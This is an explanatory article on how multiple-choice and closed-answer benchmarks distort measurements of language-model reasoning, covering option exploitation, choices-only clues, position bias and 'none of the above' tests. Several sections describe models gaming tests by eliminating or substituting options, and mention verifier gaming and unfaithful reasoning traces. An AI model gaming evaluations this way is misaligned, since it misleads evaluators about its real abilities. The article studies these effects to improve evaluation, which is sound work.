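# How multiple-choice and other closed-answer benchmarks bias findings about model reasoning

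## What are closed-answer benchmarks, and why is reasoning studied on them?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In a closed-answer benchmark, they grade each answer against a fixed key, which gives either one of the listed options or a short value such as a number. Developers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this way for years. Much of what researchers know about how these models reason comes from the same tests.

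A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The training is usually reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that such models were still new in 2024, and that by May 2026 one of them, from OpenAI, had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. It also reports that a team at Apple had called the models' reasoning an illusion because their accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. People on both sides of that dispute use scores, traces, or both as evidence.

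### The main benchmarks

A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of options, one of which the answer key marks as correct. The wrong options are called distractors. The best-known set is MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor of the same name, with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects and up to ten options per question, 9.47 on average. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from grade-school tests and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology,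 physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as the hardest part of a set of 448, limited to questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

Three mathematics benchmarks give no answer options. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test multi-step reasoning. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Its answers are short expressions, such as fractions, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes them as unique once a program has put them into a standard form. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, and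 each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. *SCOPE* (2025) lists the exam's fields as ranging from topology to linguistics.

### Options, checkable answers and subject

These benchmarks differ in whether the model sees answer options, whether a program can check the final answer, and what subject the questions cover. GPQA-Diamond combines answer options, checkable answers and science questions. If a model behaves differently on GPQA-Diamond than on a history essay, any of these three properties could be the reason.

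These properties don't always occur together. An MMLU law question has options and a checkable answer, but it isn't about mathematics. A GSM8K problem has a checkable answer but no options. A proof is also mathematics, but it has no short final value to compare with a key. Computer code is unusual because a program can check it by running tests, even though many different answers would pass.

Researchers can also convert questions from one format to another. Wang and colleagues took worked problems from a science website and had GPT-4-Turbo extract short answers from the solutions and write distractors to go with them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, instead removed the options from existing questions. Many questions depend on their options, because they refer to them ("Which of the following...") or stop mid-sentence. They excluded these questions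 from MMLU-Pro, which left 7,130 of 12,032.

### One question in four forms

One small counting problem is to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers, the multiples of 15, are in both groups, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

| Form | What the model receives | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Options-first | The question with (A) 33, (B) 47, (C) 53, (D) 59 | The letter B |
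| Reason-first | The question alone; the four options only after the model has reasoned | The letter B |
| Short free-form answer | The question alone | The number 47 |
| Full justification | The question and a request to prove the count | A sound argument |

In the options-first format, a model can reach B without counting the multiples of 15. The number 5 is not a multiple of 3, so the answer must be above 33. Adding 33 and 20 counts some numbers twice, so it must be below 53. Only 47 fits. Reaching an answer by ruling out options instead of deriving it is called elimination. It takes some thought, but less than the problem was meant to require. A model that cannot eliminate any options has one chance in four of guessing right, and it may do better if the options contain clues to the answer. Researchers measure the effect of such clues with a choices-only test, in which the model sees the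 options but not the question.

In the reason-first format, the model does its first round of reasoning before it sees the options. Suppose it wrongly counts seven multiples of 15 and arrives at 46. When the options appear, 46 is not among them, and the model can pick the nearest one and be marked correct. It could do the same in the options-first format, but in the reason-first format the trace records 46 before the model changes its answer. This separation is imperfect for reasoning models. Raman and colleagues point out that such a model can't be restricted to a one-letter reply, so it can reason again once it sees the options, including by elimination.

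With a short free-form answer, 46 is wrong, and a blind guess is very unlikely to be right. The model can also make mistakes that no option-writer thought of, which helps with diagnosis. In multiple-choice tests, according to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake. But even in a free-form test, a correct number is weak evidence of correct reasoning. A model could reach 47, the right answer, by noting that 7 of every 15 consecutive whole numbers are divisible by 3 or 5, calculating seven fifteenths of 100 as 46.67, and rounding up without justification. It might also remember the answer because the question was in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

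The rounding could lose the model credit only when the question asks for full justification, because the grader then reads the argument. A model can then earn credit for a sound method despite an arithmetic slip. It can also win over a careless grader with fluent prose, which wouldn't help in the other three forms. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, combined the last two forms by asking models for numbered steps with the final answer in a box. It left out multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses. The final answers could still be checked, but someone had to judge the steps.

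### Why researchers choose closed answers

The oldest reason for using multiple choice is efficiency. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a 1914 reading test whose author wanted an efficient way to measure schoolchildren's comprehension. Machine scoring later made the format ubiquitous. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it for MMLU because generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate. Originally, they tested the model without having it generate any reasoning. They gave it a question ending in "Answer:" and took whichever of A, B, C and D it rated most probable as its choice.

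Grading is harder when models write freely, even with a fixed answer key, because a program has to find the answer in the text and recognise equivalent expressions. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different extraction rules can change a model's accuracy on MATH by up to 5%. On MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues tried two search patterns and, if both failed, picked an option at random as the model's answer. Another method, answer matching, uses a second language model to compare a free-form answer with a reference answer. It handles varied wording better, but the second model can make its own errors.

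Closed answers are also used in training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant way to scale up reasoning. In its simplest version, the model writes many traces for the same question, a program compares only the final answers with the key, not the steps, and training makes the traces with matching answers more likely. Developers can run this on millions of attempts at mathematics problems, but it is hard to use for tasks such as speechwriting, which have no single correct answer.

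A short list of possible answers also helps researchers study the traces themselves. One concern is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace shows what actually produced the answer. In a hint test, an experimenter adds a suggested answer to the prompt, often just a letter, and checks whether the trace mentions the suggestion when the model adopts it. In forced answering, the experimenter cuts a trace short and makes the model answer at once. Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which of four letters the model will give. All of these are much easier when a changed answer is simply a change from B to C than with an essay, where the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as a change.

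Each of these choices is sensible on its own. Together, they mean that developers train reasoning models on checkable questions, and researchers then study the models' traces on the same kind of question. Traces on these questions are probably the most similar to those that training rewarded.

### What people ask language models to do

Ordinary users seem to ask few multiple-choice questions. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 94,145 conversation samples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to upload through a browser extension, and found that almost all queries asked for free-form text. Raman and colleagues credit the study with a figure of 7.2% for multiple-choice-style queries, but its text gives no share for multiple choice. Balepur and colleagues estimated the 7.2% by adding the study's shares for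 requests for evaluation (4.3%) and requests for comparison (2.9%). Requests for evaluation include, for example, asking for comments on a résumé, so 7.2% is best read as a ceiling, and the share of users who paste in a question with lettered options was presumably much lower.

The data are also old, and people who upload their chats may not be typical. But newer figures do not suggest a shift toward exam questions. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing was the largest topic in work-related conversations, at 38% in the Australian sample and 40% in OpenAI's global data.

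A test can be useful even if it doesn't match everyday use. A written driving test looks nothing like driving, but it can still pick out people who don't know the rules. People have defended multiple choice in a similar way, and Raman and colleagues grant that scores have tended to track performance on real tasks well enough. Whether they still do for reasoning models is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the gap between scores with and without answer options.

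### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Reasoning is a construct, something nobody can measure directly the way one can measure a person's height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark designers deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword, and used a language model to cut those to 522. Then 29 experts read these papers and kept 445 benchmarks. For each benchmark, one reviewer filled in a codebook on the ability under test, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims, and a second sorted the responses into standard categories. The resulting percentages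 are approximate, because when two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement after correction for chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

Of the benchmarks in the review, 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part, and 18.5% used nothing else. Short free responses of a few words appeared in 38.5%. Exact matching against an answer key was far more common, with 81.3% using it at least in part and 40.7% exclusively, so many closed-answer benchmarks don't rely on multiple choice. The review counts every benchmark once, but a few famous ones get most of the attention. According to Balepur and colleagues, multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard.

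Many benchmarks also reused existing material. Bean and colleagues report that 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. (Elsewhere they give 38.2% as the figure for earlier benchmarks and exams combined, which cannot be right if the 42.6% is correct.) They use AIME to illustrate the danger of reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

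One common kind of evidence is agreement between tests. If MATH and AIME both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But two multiple-choice tests could also agree because models can do well on both by eliminating wrong options. In a 1959 paper that Bean and colleagues cite, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed this problem by measuring each trait with more than one method. For language models, that would mean asking the same questions in several formats.

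Research on reasoning relies on two separate inferences. The first is from a score to an ability. For example, if a model got 90% of the questions right, researchers infer that it can solve similar problems. The second is from traces on one kind of task to traces in general. For example, if the model's written steps were faithful on science questions, researchers infer that they will be faithful when it gives legal advice. Discussions of validity usually focus on the first inference.

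Either can fail without the other. Suppose a model picks 47 by elimination and writes in its trace that only 47 lies between 33 and 53. The trace is accurate, and would be just as accurate on other tasks, but the score overstates the model's ability to count. A second model might count correctly in any format, so its score is good evidence of ability. Its trace matters on this problem because it needs the written arithmetic to get the answer. If asked whether a tenant should sue, the same model might settle on a view early and write the reasons afterwards, and testing it on more counting problems would not reveal this.

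## How much do answer options change a reasoning model's score?

Showing a model the answer options can raise its score by more than the gap between a weak model and a strong one. Raman and colleagues report that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They report an even larger difference for reasoning models. For comparison, they cite MMLU scores of 88.7% for GPT-4 and 66.0% for the smaller Gemma 7B, a gap of less than 23 points.

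The 30-to-40-point figure and the study's other numbers below come from its October 2025 version, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The July 2025 version covered 25 models. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference has the same model and benchmark counts as the October version, but Raman and colleagues are more cautious in its summary, writing that options "sometimes" produce much higher scores.

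### How the comparison worked

Raman and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models and 16 others on the same questions in several formats, including free-form, options-first and reason-first. They converted multiple-choice benchmarks to free-form and free-form benchmarks to multiple-choice. They kept 62.81% of the questions in Open-LLM, a collection that includes ARC and several tests of common sense, reading and medicine, after filtering it in the same way as MMLU-Pro.

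For GSM8K and MATH, the study used multiple-choice versions that another team had built by collecting wrong answers from 60 open-source models. Because the distractors are mistakes that models have made, a model that goes wrong has a fair chance of finding its own wrong answer among the options. The options should therefore help less than implausible numbers would. The study also included STEER-ME, an economic reasoning benchmark with numbers or formulas as answers and program-generated options.

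A program also graded the free-form answers. It rounded the number in the answer key to as many significant figures as the model had given, and it checked whether two formulas were algebraically equivalent. Raman and colleagues first ran the program on the answer keys and included in the main comparison only the questions whose keyed answers it could handle. This excluded any law question with options such as "State law, because...", where the reason is part of the answer. The main result therefore probably applies more to questions answered with numbers and formulas than to questions that need a sentence.

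Strict grading may also widen the gap. In a free-form test, a model loses the mark for a correct answer if the grading program doesn't recognise the form it is written in. This is very unlikely in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Lucky guesses account for some of the gap between scores with and without options. Suppose a model answers a fraction F of the questions correctly without options, and that with k options it still answers those correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score with options is then F + (1 − F)/k, which for four options is 0.75 × F + 0.25.

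A model that scores 0.60 on free-form questions should score 0.70 on a four-option version if it guesses blindly on the questions it can't answer. With ten options, it should score 0.64. If it scores 0.85 on the four-option test, guessing explains 0.10 of the 0.25 gain and leaves 0.15 unexplained. Raman and colleagues call this unexplained part exploitation, and found it in nearly every model they tested.

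The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, but many models will have partial knowledge. In the example, the model fails 40 of every 100 questions without options, and to reach 85 it must get 25 of those 40 right when given options. If it can rule out two options on each of the 40, it would get 20 right on average by guessing between the other two, for a total of 80. Partial knowledge would then account for 10 of the 15 unexplained points.

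Whether using the answer options counts as exploitation depends on what the score is for. A doctor who can rule out two of four diagnoses knows something about the patient's condition. But doctors don't normally get a list of four diagnoses that is guaranteed to include the right one, and the multiple-choice score includes the benefit of having that list.

The part of the gain that guessing doesn't explain is also hard to compare across models because scores can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% without options, so adding them could raise its score by no more than 23 points. The pattern of 30-to-40-point gains therefore can't include o3, whose size OpenAI has not published. Blind guessing among four options on the questions o3 missed would lift its score to about 83%, so even a perfect score would leave only 17 points unexplained.

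Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so differences in their unexplained gains come mostly from their free-form scores. This partly explains why size did not correlate with exploitation among reasoning models, and why the three highest exploitation values belonged to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. These small models had more room to gain, so their high values don't mean that they were better at using options.

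The same ceiling matters for models newer than those in the study, the latest of which date from 2025. As free-form scores on these benchmarks approach 100%, the gap has to shrink, however much the models use the options. A small gap on an easy benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about the gap on a hard one.

### What models do with the options

A model whose own answer isn't among the options could pick the nearest one, such as 47 after calculating 46 in the counting problem. Raman and colleagues checked for this in questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. The correct option was the one nearest to the model's free-form answer in only about 23% of these cases.

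The rate varied a lot by model. It was 20.8% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but 54.5% for Mistral 7B and 85.7% for Gemma-3 12B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Choosing the nearest option therefore seems to explain much of the gain that some non-reasoning models get from answer options, but only a minority of the gain for reasoning models.

A model can also test the options. If a question asks for the solution to x³ + 2x = 33 and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can substitute 3, get 27 + 6 = 33, and answer without solving the cubic from scratch, which is harder. In earlier work on economics questions, Raman and colleagues observed models substituting options in this way and found that the options tended to steer the models' reasoning. Options can also clear up an ambiguous question by showing, for example, whether the answer should be a percentage or a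 sum of money.

Chance variation probably accounts for some of the other cases. The reasoning models ran with settings that make their output vary between attempts, and the main scores count one attempt per question. A model that failed the free-form version might have passed it on a second try. Chance variation would make a model get some questions right only with options and others right only without them, so it can't explain a large average gap.

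### Reasoning before seeing the options

If options help by guiding the reasoning, a model that finishes its reasoning before it sees them should score about as well as in a free-form test. Raman and colleagues found this for models they could restrict to a one-letter reply after the options appeared. They concluded that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form performance as long as models reasoned only before seeing the options.

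A model can give the right free-form answer and still pick the wrong letter. In one study, the rate of this error was 0.78% for Llama-3 8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. For one analysis, the researchers therefore gave a model credit if it was right either in the free-form test or after seeing the options.

That analysis tried to separate two ways that options help a model. Some options give clues even when the model can't see the question, and others help only in combination with the question. To isolate the second kind of help, Raman and colleagues subtracted each model's choices-only score from its options-first score, subtracted chance from its reason-first score, and compared the results. For example, a model that scores 0.85 options-first and 0.35 choices-only has 0.50 left. If its reason-first score is 0.65, it has 0.40 left after subtracting chance, which is 0.25 with four options. The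 difference of 0.10 would be the help that came from reasoning about the question and the options together.

The difference was positive for all but one model. It was larger for the Qwen3 reasoning models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off for the last step, than for any non-reasoning model. The subtraction is approximate, because a model may not use the same clues once it can see the question. Giving credit for either answer biases the analysis against the finding, which makes the finding more convincing.

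Most reasoning models have no such switch. With their second round of reasoning and the generous rule, they scored higher than in the options-first format. So a reason-first score can stand in for a free-form score only if the tester can prevent a second round of reasoning. Telling the model to answer with one letter doesn't prevent it. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam for law schools. When told to reply with only a letter, GPT-5 still reasoned first and scored 98.6%, compared with 98.8% with a minimal prompt.

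### "None of the above"

Elimination works because one of the options has to be right. Testers can remove that guarantee by replacing an option with "none of the above". Raman and colleagues used "No other option is correct" instead, because they shuffled the options. On four-option questions, the phrase replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time and a random wrong option otherwise.

Replacing an option with "none of the above" makes elimination harder but doesn't always prevent it. In the counting problem, with the options 33, 47, 53 and 59, a model that knows only that the answer lies between 33 and 53 can choose 47. If "none of the above" replaces 59, the model has to count to decide between 47 and "none of the above". But if it replaces 47, the model can rule out the three remaining numbers and choose "none of the above" without counting.

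Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower in a reason-first test with this substitution than in the ordinary options-first test, and smaller models lost more. The two tests differ in both the order and the substitution, but reasoning first hadn't lowered these models' scores by itself, so the substitution is the more likely cause.

A score could also drop because models choose "none of the above" too often. Raman and colleagues checked this by measuring precision, the share of a model's "none of the above" answers that were right, and recall, the share of questions with "none of the above" as the right answer on which the model chose it. Their example is DeepSeek-R1 70B, a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of the full DeepSeek-R1. Its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.58. When one of the listed answers was right, it avoided "none of the above" 94% of the time.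 It more often made the opposite mistake, choosing a wrong answer from the list when the right one had been removed.

Precision depends on how often "none of the above" is the correct answer. The figures for this model imply that it was correct for about 37% of the questions. If it were correct for 25%, the same behaviour would give a lower precision of about 0.76, but the conclusion about this model would be the same.

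The evidence for other reasoning models is weaker. Raman and colleagues write that most show the same pattern, but their detailed tables cover only seven, and only the three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 clearly fit it. QwQ-32B had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning had 0.41 and 0.31. The figures for the two larger Phi-4 models could be right only if "none of the above" was the correct answer to nearly every question. The study's design rules that out, so something probably went wrong in the scoring.

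A "none of the above" option can also change how a model approaches the test. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for other models. The reasoning models' traces suggest that they often treated the item as a trick question.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) automated the substitution to make old benchmarks harder. They replaced one random option in each question with "none of the above". This fails on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, because removing the best answer makes the second-best one correct. They trained a classifier to find such questions, about 20% of those in MMLU and its two variants, and left them unchanged. The average score of 18 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, fell by 12.1 points across seven benchmarks.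 Because that average includes the unchanged questions, it probably understates the effect on the changed ones.

The models in that test answered without reasoning first. When Elhady and colleagues let 14 of them reason on the harder knowledge benchmarks, scores dropped by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 without reasoning. Two small distillations of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned, about half of what they lost otherwise. But two Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training lost only 1.7 and 1.4 points, so such training isn't necessary for a small drop. The commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost 3.9 and 8.2 points, but neither is a reasoning model. The two DeepSeek-R1 distillations are therefore the study's only examples of reasoning models.

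These drops measure more than elimination. Elhady and colleagues cite education research showing that people also avoid "none of the above" when it is right, because it makes them less confident. DeepSeek-R1 70B's recall of 0.58 would fit a similar reluctance. Contamination could also contribute, since a model that has memorised the correct option can't use that memory once the option is removed.

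### Order and labels

The order of the options shouldn't affect the score, but in 2023 and 2024 it often did. Researchers found that models favoured certain positions or letters, and proposed several corrections. *SCOPE* reviews this work and also tests Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 67.0% on MMLU with the options in their normal order and 53.3% when the correct answers were all in the positions it chose least often.

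In a separate test, removing the letters from the options barely changed Haiku's score (67.6% against 67.1%), and shuffling the options lowered it to 64.6%. *SCOPE* also reports 23.8% for doing both, but this is more likely to be a scoring error than a real effect because it is below the 25% expected from guessing. None of the models in *SCOPE* was a reasoning model.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that includes newer models. The researchers made four versions of MMLU, with every correct answer at A in the first, at B in the second, and so on. They measured bias as the difference between a model's best and worst scores across the four versions. For other languages, they used a smaller sample from a translated MMLU. All the results in the table are from models with their extended reasoning mode off, though in two columns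 the prompt asked them to think step by step.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Reasoning step by step reduced the bias for most models in English, but it didn't change GPT-5.2's gap. That gap grew to 8.1 points when the prompt also included five worked examples, and reached 20.8 points in Chinese. The conclusion that larger models are robust to option order holds better in English than in other languages.

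Li and colleagues also conclude that models in extended reasoning mode are nearly immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less biased in this mode, but DeepSeek-V4 had almost no bias even without it.

Ku's law-school study supports the conclusion with a wider range of models. Shuffling the options did not significantly change the score of any of the eight reasoning models. Ku also found no significant departure from an even spread in how often the models chose each letter. This second check matters because a stable score is only weak evidence that a model has no preferred letter. A model that picks C too often would gain marks where the correct answer moved to C and lose about as many where it moved away.

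Individual answers were less stable than the totals. After the shuffle, the six stronger models switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and two small distillations switched on 25% to 30%. One of the distillations lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. The order of the options was probably not the main cause, because this model often changed its answer even when the question was unchanged. It gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35.3% of the questions. The stronger models scored between 93% and 99%, so they had few wrong answers that could reveal a preference for one position.

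NeuronFeed, a news site, describes a study with a different result, in which position bias grew with trace length. The full DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the longest quarter of its traces. If this holds up, long traces could bring back some of the bias that short ones remove, mainly on the hard questions that need long traces, and a low average bias score would not reveal it.

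### More options and different ways of reading the answer

Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer, but Raman and colleagues stress in their 2026 summary that better distractors don't reliably stop models from using the options. A model can still test each option on a longer list. If it can quickly rule out eight of ten, a guess between the remaining two has a 50% chance of being right.

These comparisons also depend on how testers read the model's answer. Older tests, including the original MMLU test, often took the most probable letter as the model's answer. According to *SCOPE*, other researchers found that the order of the options matters less when testers read the answer from the model's written text. Some of the order bias measured in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come from how testers read answers. This is less of an issue for reasoning models because they write before they answer.

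Raman and colleagues used both methods. For written reasoning, their program searched for a boxed answer and then for the word "Answer". For one-letter replies, they compared two ways of ending the prompt and kept the one that gave the correct letter the higher probability. This rule slightly favours the model, so it may have raised non-reasoning models' reason-first scores a little.

### When options lower the score

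Distractors can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on medical exam questions in seven formats: the original multiple-choice question, five altered versions and a free-form version. The alterations included removing the letters, replacing the correct answer with "None of the provided options" and asking for all the wrong options. Large models usually scored higher with options, but smaller models often did better without them.

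The grading method may explain part of that reversal. A language model, Qwen3-32B, matched each free-form answer to the closest of the original options, so a vague answer from a small model could get credit because a stronger model interpreted it. This probably didn't happen often, since human checkers agreed with the matches 95.5% of the time in a sample of 300. If no option matched, a second model judged the answer directly. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these judgments and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable.

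Grading could also explain why Raman and colleagues found such large gains from options. Their program rejected answers it couldn't parse or match, whereas the judges in the medical study accepted different wordings. The two studies also used different questions, and neither shows how large the gap would be if the same models answered the same questions under both grading methods.

Cocchieri and colleagues also counted how many questions each model got right in all seven formats. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the formats but got only 58.0% of the questions right in all seven. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 55.1% and 8.9%. Any measure that requires seven correct answers per question will be low. If errors were independent and equally common in every format, a model that averaged 84.4% would get about 30% of the questions right in all seven. GPT-5-mini scored well above that, so it mostly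 got the same questions right each time. But one difficult format can lower the score, and "None of the provided options" caused the largest drop for models of all sizes.

### High correlation, different levels

In a 2003 review of studies of human test-takers, Michael Rodriguez found that multiple-choice and free-form scores correlate strongly when the questions are worded the same apart from the options. If the same is true of language models, the better model will usually score higher on multiple-choice tests.

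Scores with and without answer options can be highly correlated and still differ. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% without options. If they guess blindly among four options whenever they don't know the answer, they will score 55%, 70% and 85%. The correlation is perfect, but the multiple-choice scores are 15, 10 and 5 points too high. Raising every score by the same amount would also leave the correlation unchanged.

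Answer options can also change the gap between models. Suppose they lower a small model's score from 60% to 50% and raise a large model's score from 80% to 90%. The large model's lead would double from 20 points to 40, and someone who looked only at multiple-choice scores would overestimate the benefit of the larger model. These numbers are invented, but the medical study found the same pattern of a small model losing points and a large model gaining them.

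Rankings also become unreliable when models differ enough in how much they depend on the options. Elhady and colleagues found that the untuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% on the original benchmarks, about 2 points behind Llama-3.1-70B at 76.8%. After the "none of the above" substitution, which kept the same questions and the multiple-choice format, the gap grew to about 12 points.

A company choosing between two models can usually rely on multiple-choice scores if the models are far apart. If it wants to know whether a model will answer at least 80% of its customers' questions correctly, it needs free-form results. With four options per question, a model that knows exactly 80% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 85%. A model that knows far fewer answers could reach the same score through partial knowledge.

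## How do models pick the right option without seeing the question?

A language model can often pick the correct option without seeing the question. If the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum, for example, the question probably asks which resource is renewable, and the answer is probably trees. Researchers measure how often models can do this with choices-only tests, which show the options but hide the question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, a model would score no better than chance.

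In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks without showing them the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. To check whether the models had memorised the answer letters, the researchers showed them the questions with identical or blank options. The models then scored close to that baseline, though this check would miss a model that remembered an answer's wording but not its letter. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option on its own than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing the options.

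### Generating an answer and recognising one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) explains these results by distinguishing two tasks. To generate an answer, a model has to produce a correct one from the question alone. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to tell the correct answer from a few wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Any consistent difference between right and wrong options helps with discrimination, even one that has nothing to do with the subject. If the correct options in a history test were always the longest, a model could get full marks by picking the longest option, without knowing any history.

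Picking the best of several options is also easier than judging whether a single proposed answer is right. A model that could reliably judge any answer could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a model that can pick the best of four options may be unable to judge an answer shown on its own, because it relies on the guarantee that one of the four is correct.

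### What a classifier can learn from the options

To measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, to predict that answer without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's separate training questions where these existed. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test questions and measured its accuracy on the other half.

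| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's score | Score after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in 285 fields, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The last column estimates the share of answers that the options reveal, using the guessing formula from the previous section in reverse. By this measure, the options in MMLU-Pro reveal almost twice the share that those in MMLU do, although the raw scores are nearly the same. The true difference is slightly smaller, because some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options, so chance is a little above 10%.

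Chandak and colleagues' classifier picked the right option on MMLU-Pro 41% of the time without seeing the question, even though the benchmark has extra options to make guessing harder. A likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote those extra options. Suppose a question has four original options and six machine-written ones. A classifier that recognises GPT-4-Turbo's style can discard the six and guess among the other four, which raises its expected score from 10% to 25%. If it then does as well on those four as their classifier did on MMLU, it reaches 39%, close to the measured 41%. A real classifier wouldn't spot every machine-written option, so other clues must contribute too.

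Some of those clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro biology question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The correct option lists six components, while most of the others list three. In a chemistry question about entropy, the correct answer is "0" and each of the nine distractors is a number followed by "J/K". A test-taker could answer correctly by picking the only option without a unit.

HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, fits the same explanation. People wrote the correct endings, and a model wrote the wrong ones. HellaSwag had the highest choices-only score in *Artifacts or Abduction*, at 58.5% for LLaMA-2 70B. The trained classifier reached 87%. Chance is 25% for both.

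*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) studied how common each option's subject is in large collections of text. Of Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for instance, Paris is written about the most. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the options and counted how many were closest in meaning to each one. Always picking the most common option beat random guessing by up to 9 percentage points on factual science and psychology questions. Distractors written by language models often showed similar patterns to distractors written by people, so this clue doesn't explain why MMLU-Pro is worse than MMLU.

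### Clues that exist and clues that models use

A classifier's score shows how much of a test a model could exploit. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training such a classifier before release so that designers can find and rewrite the questions with the strongest clues. The score doesn't show how often an ordinary model uses these clues, especially when it can also see the question.

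When Chandak and colleagues gave the same Qwen3-4B model only the options, without first training it on them, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. This is above chance but well below the 41% it reached after training. Most models evaluated on MMLU-Pro have had no such training, though their training data may have included similar questions.

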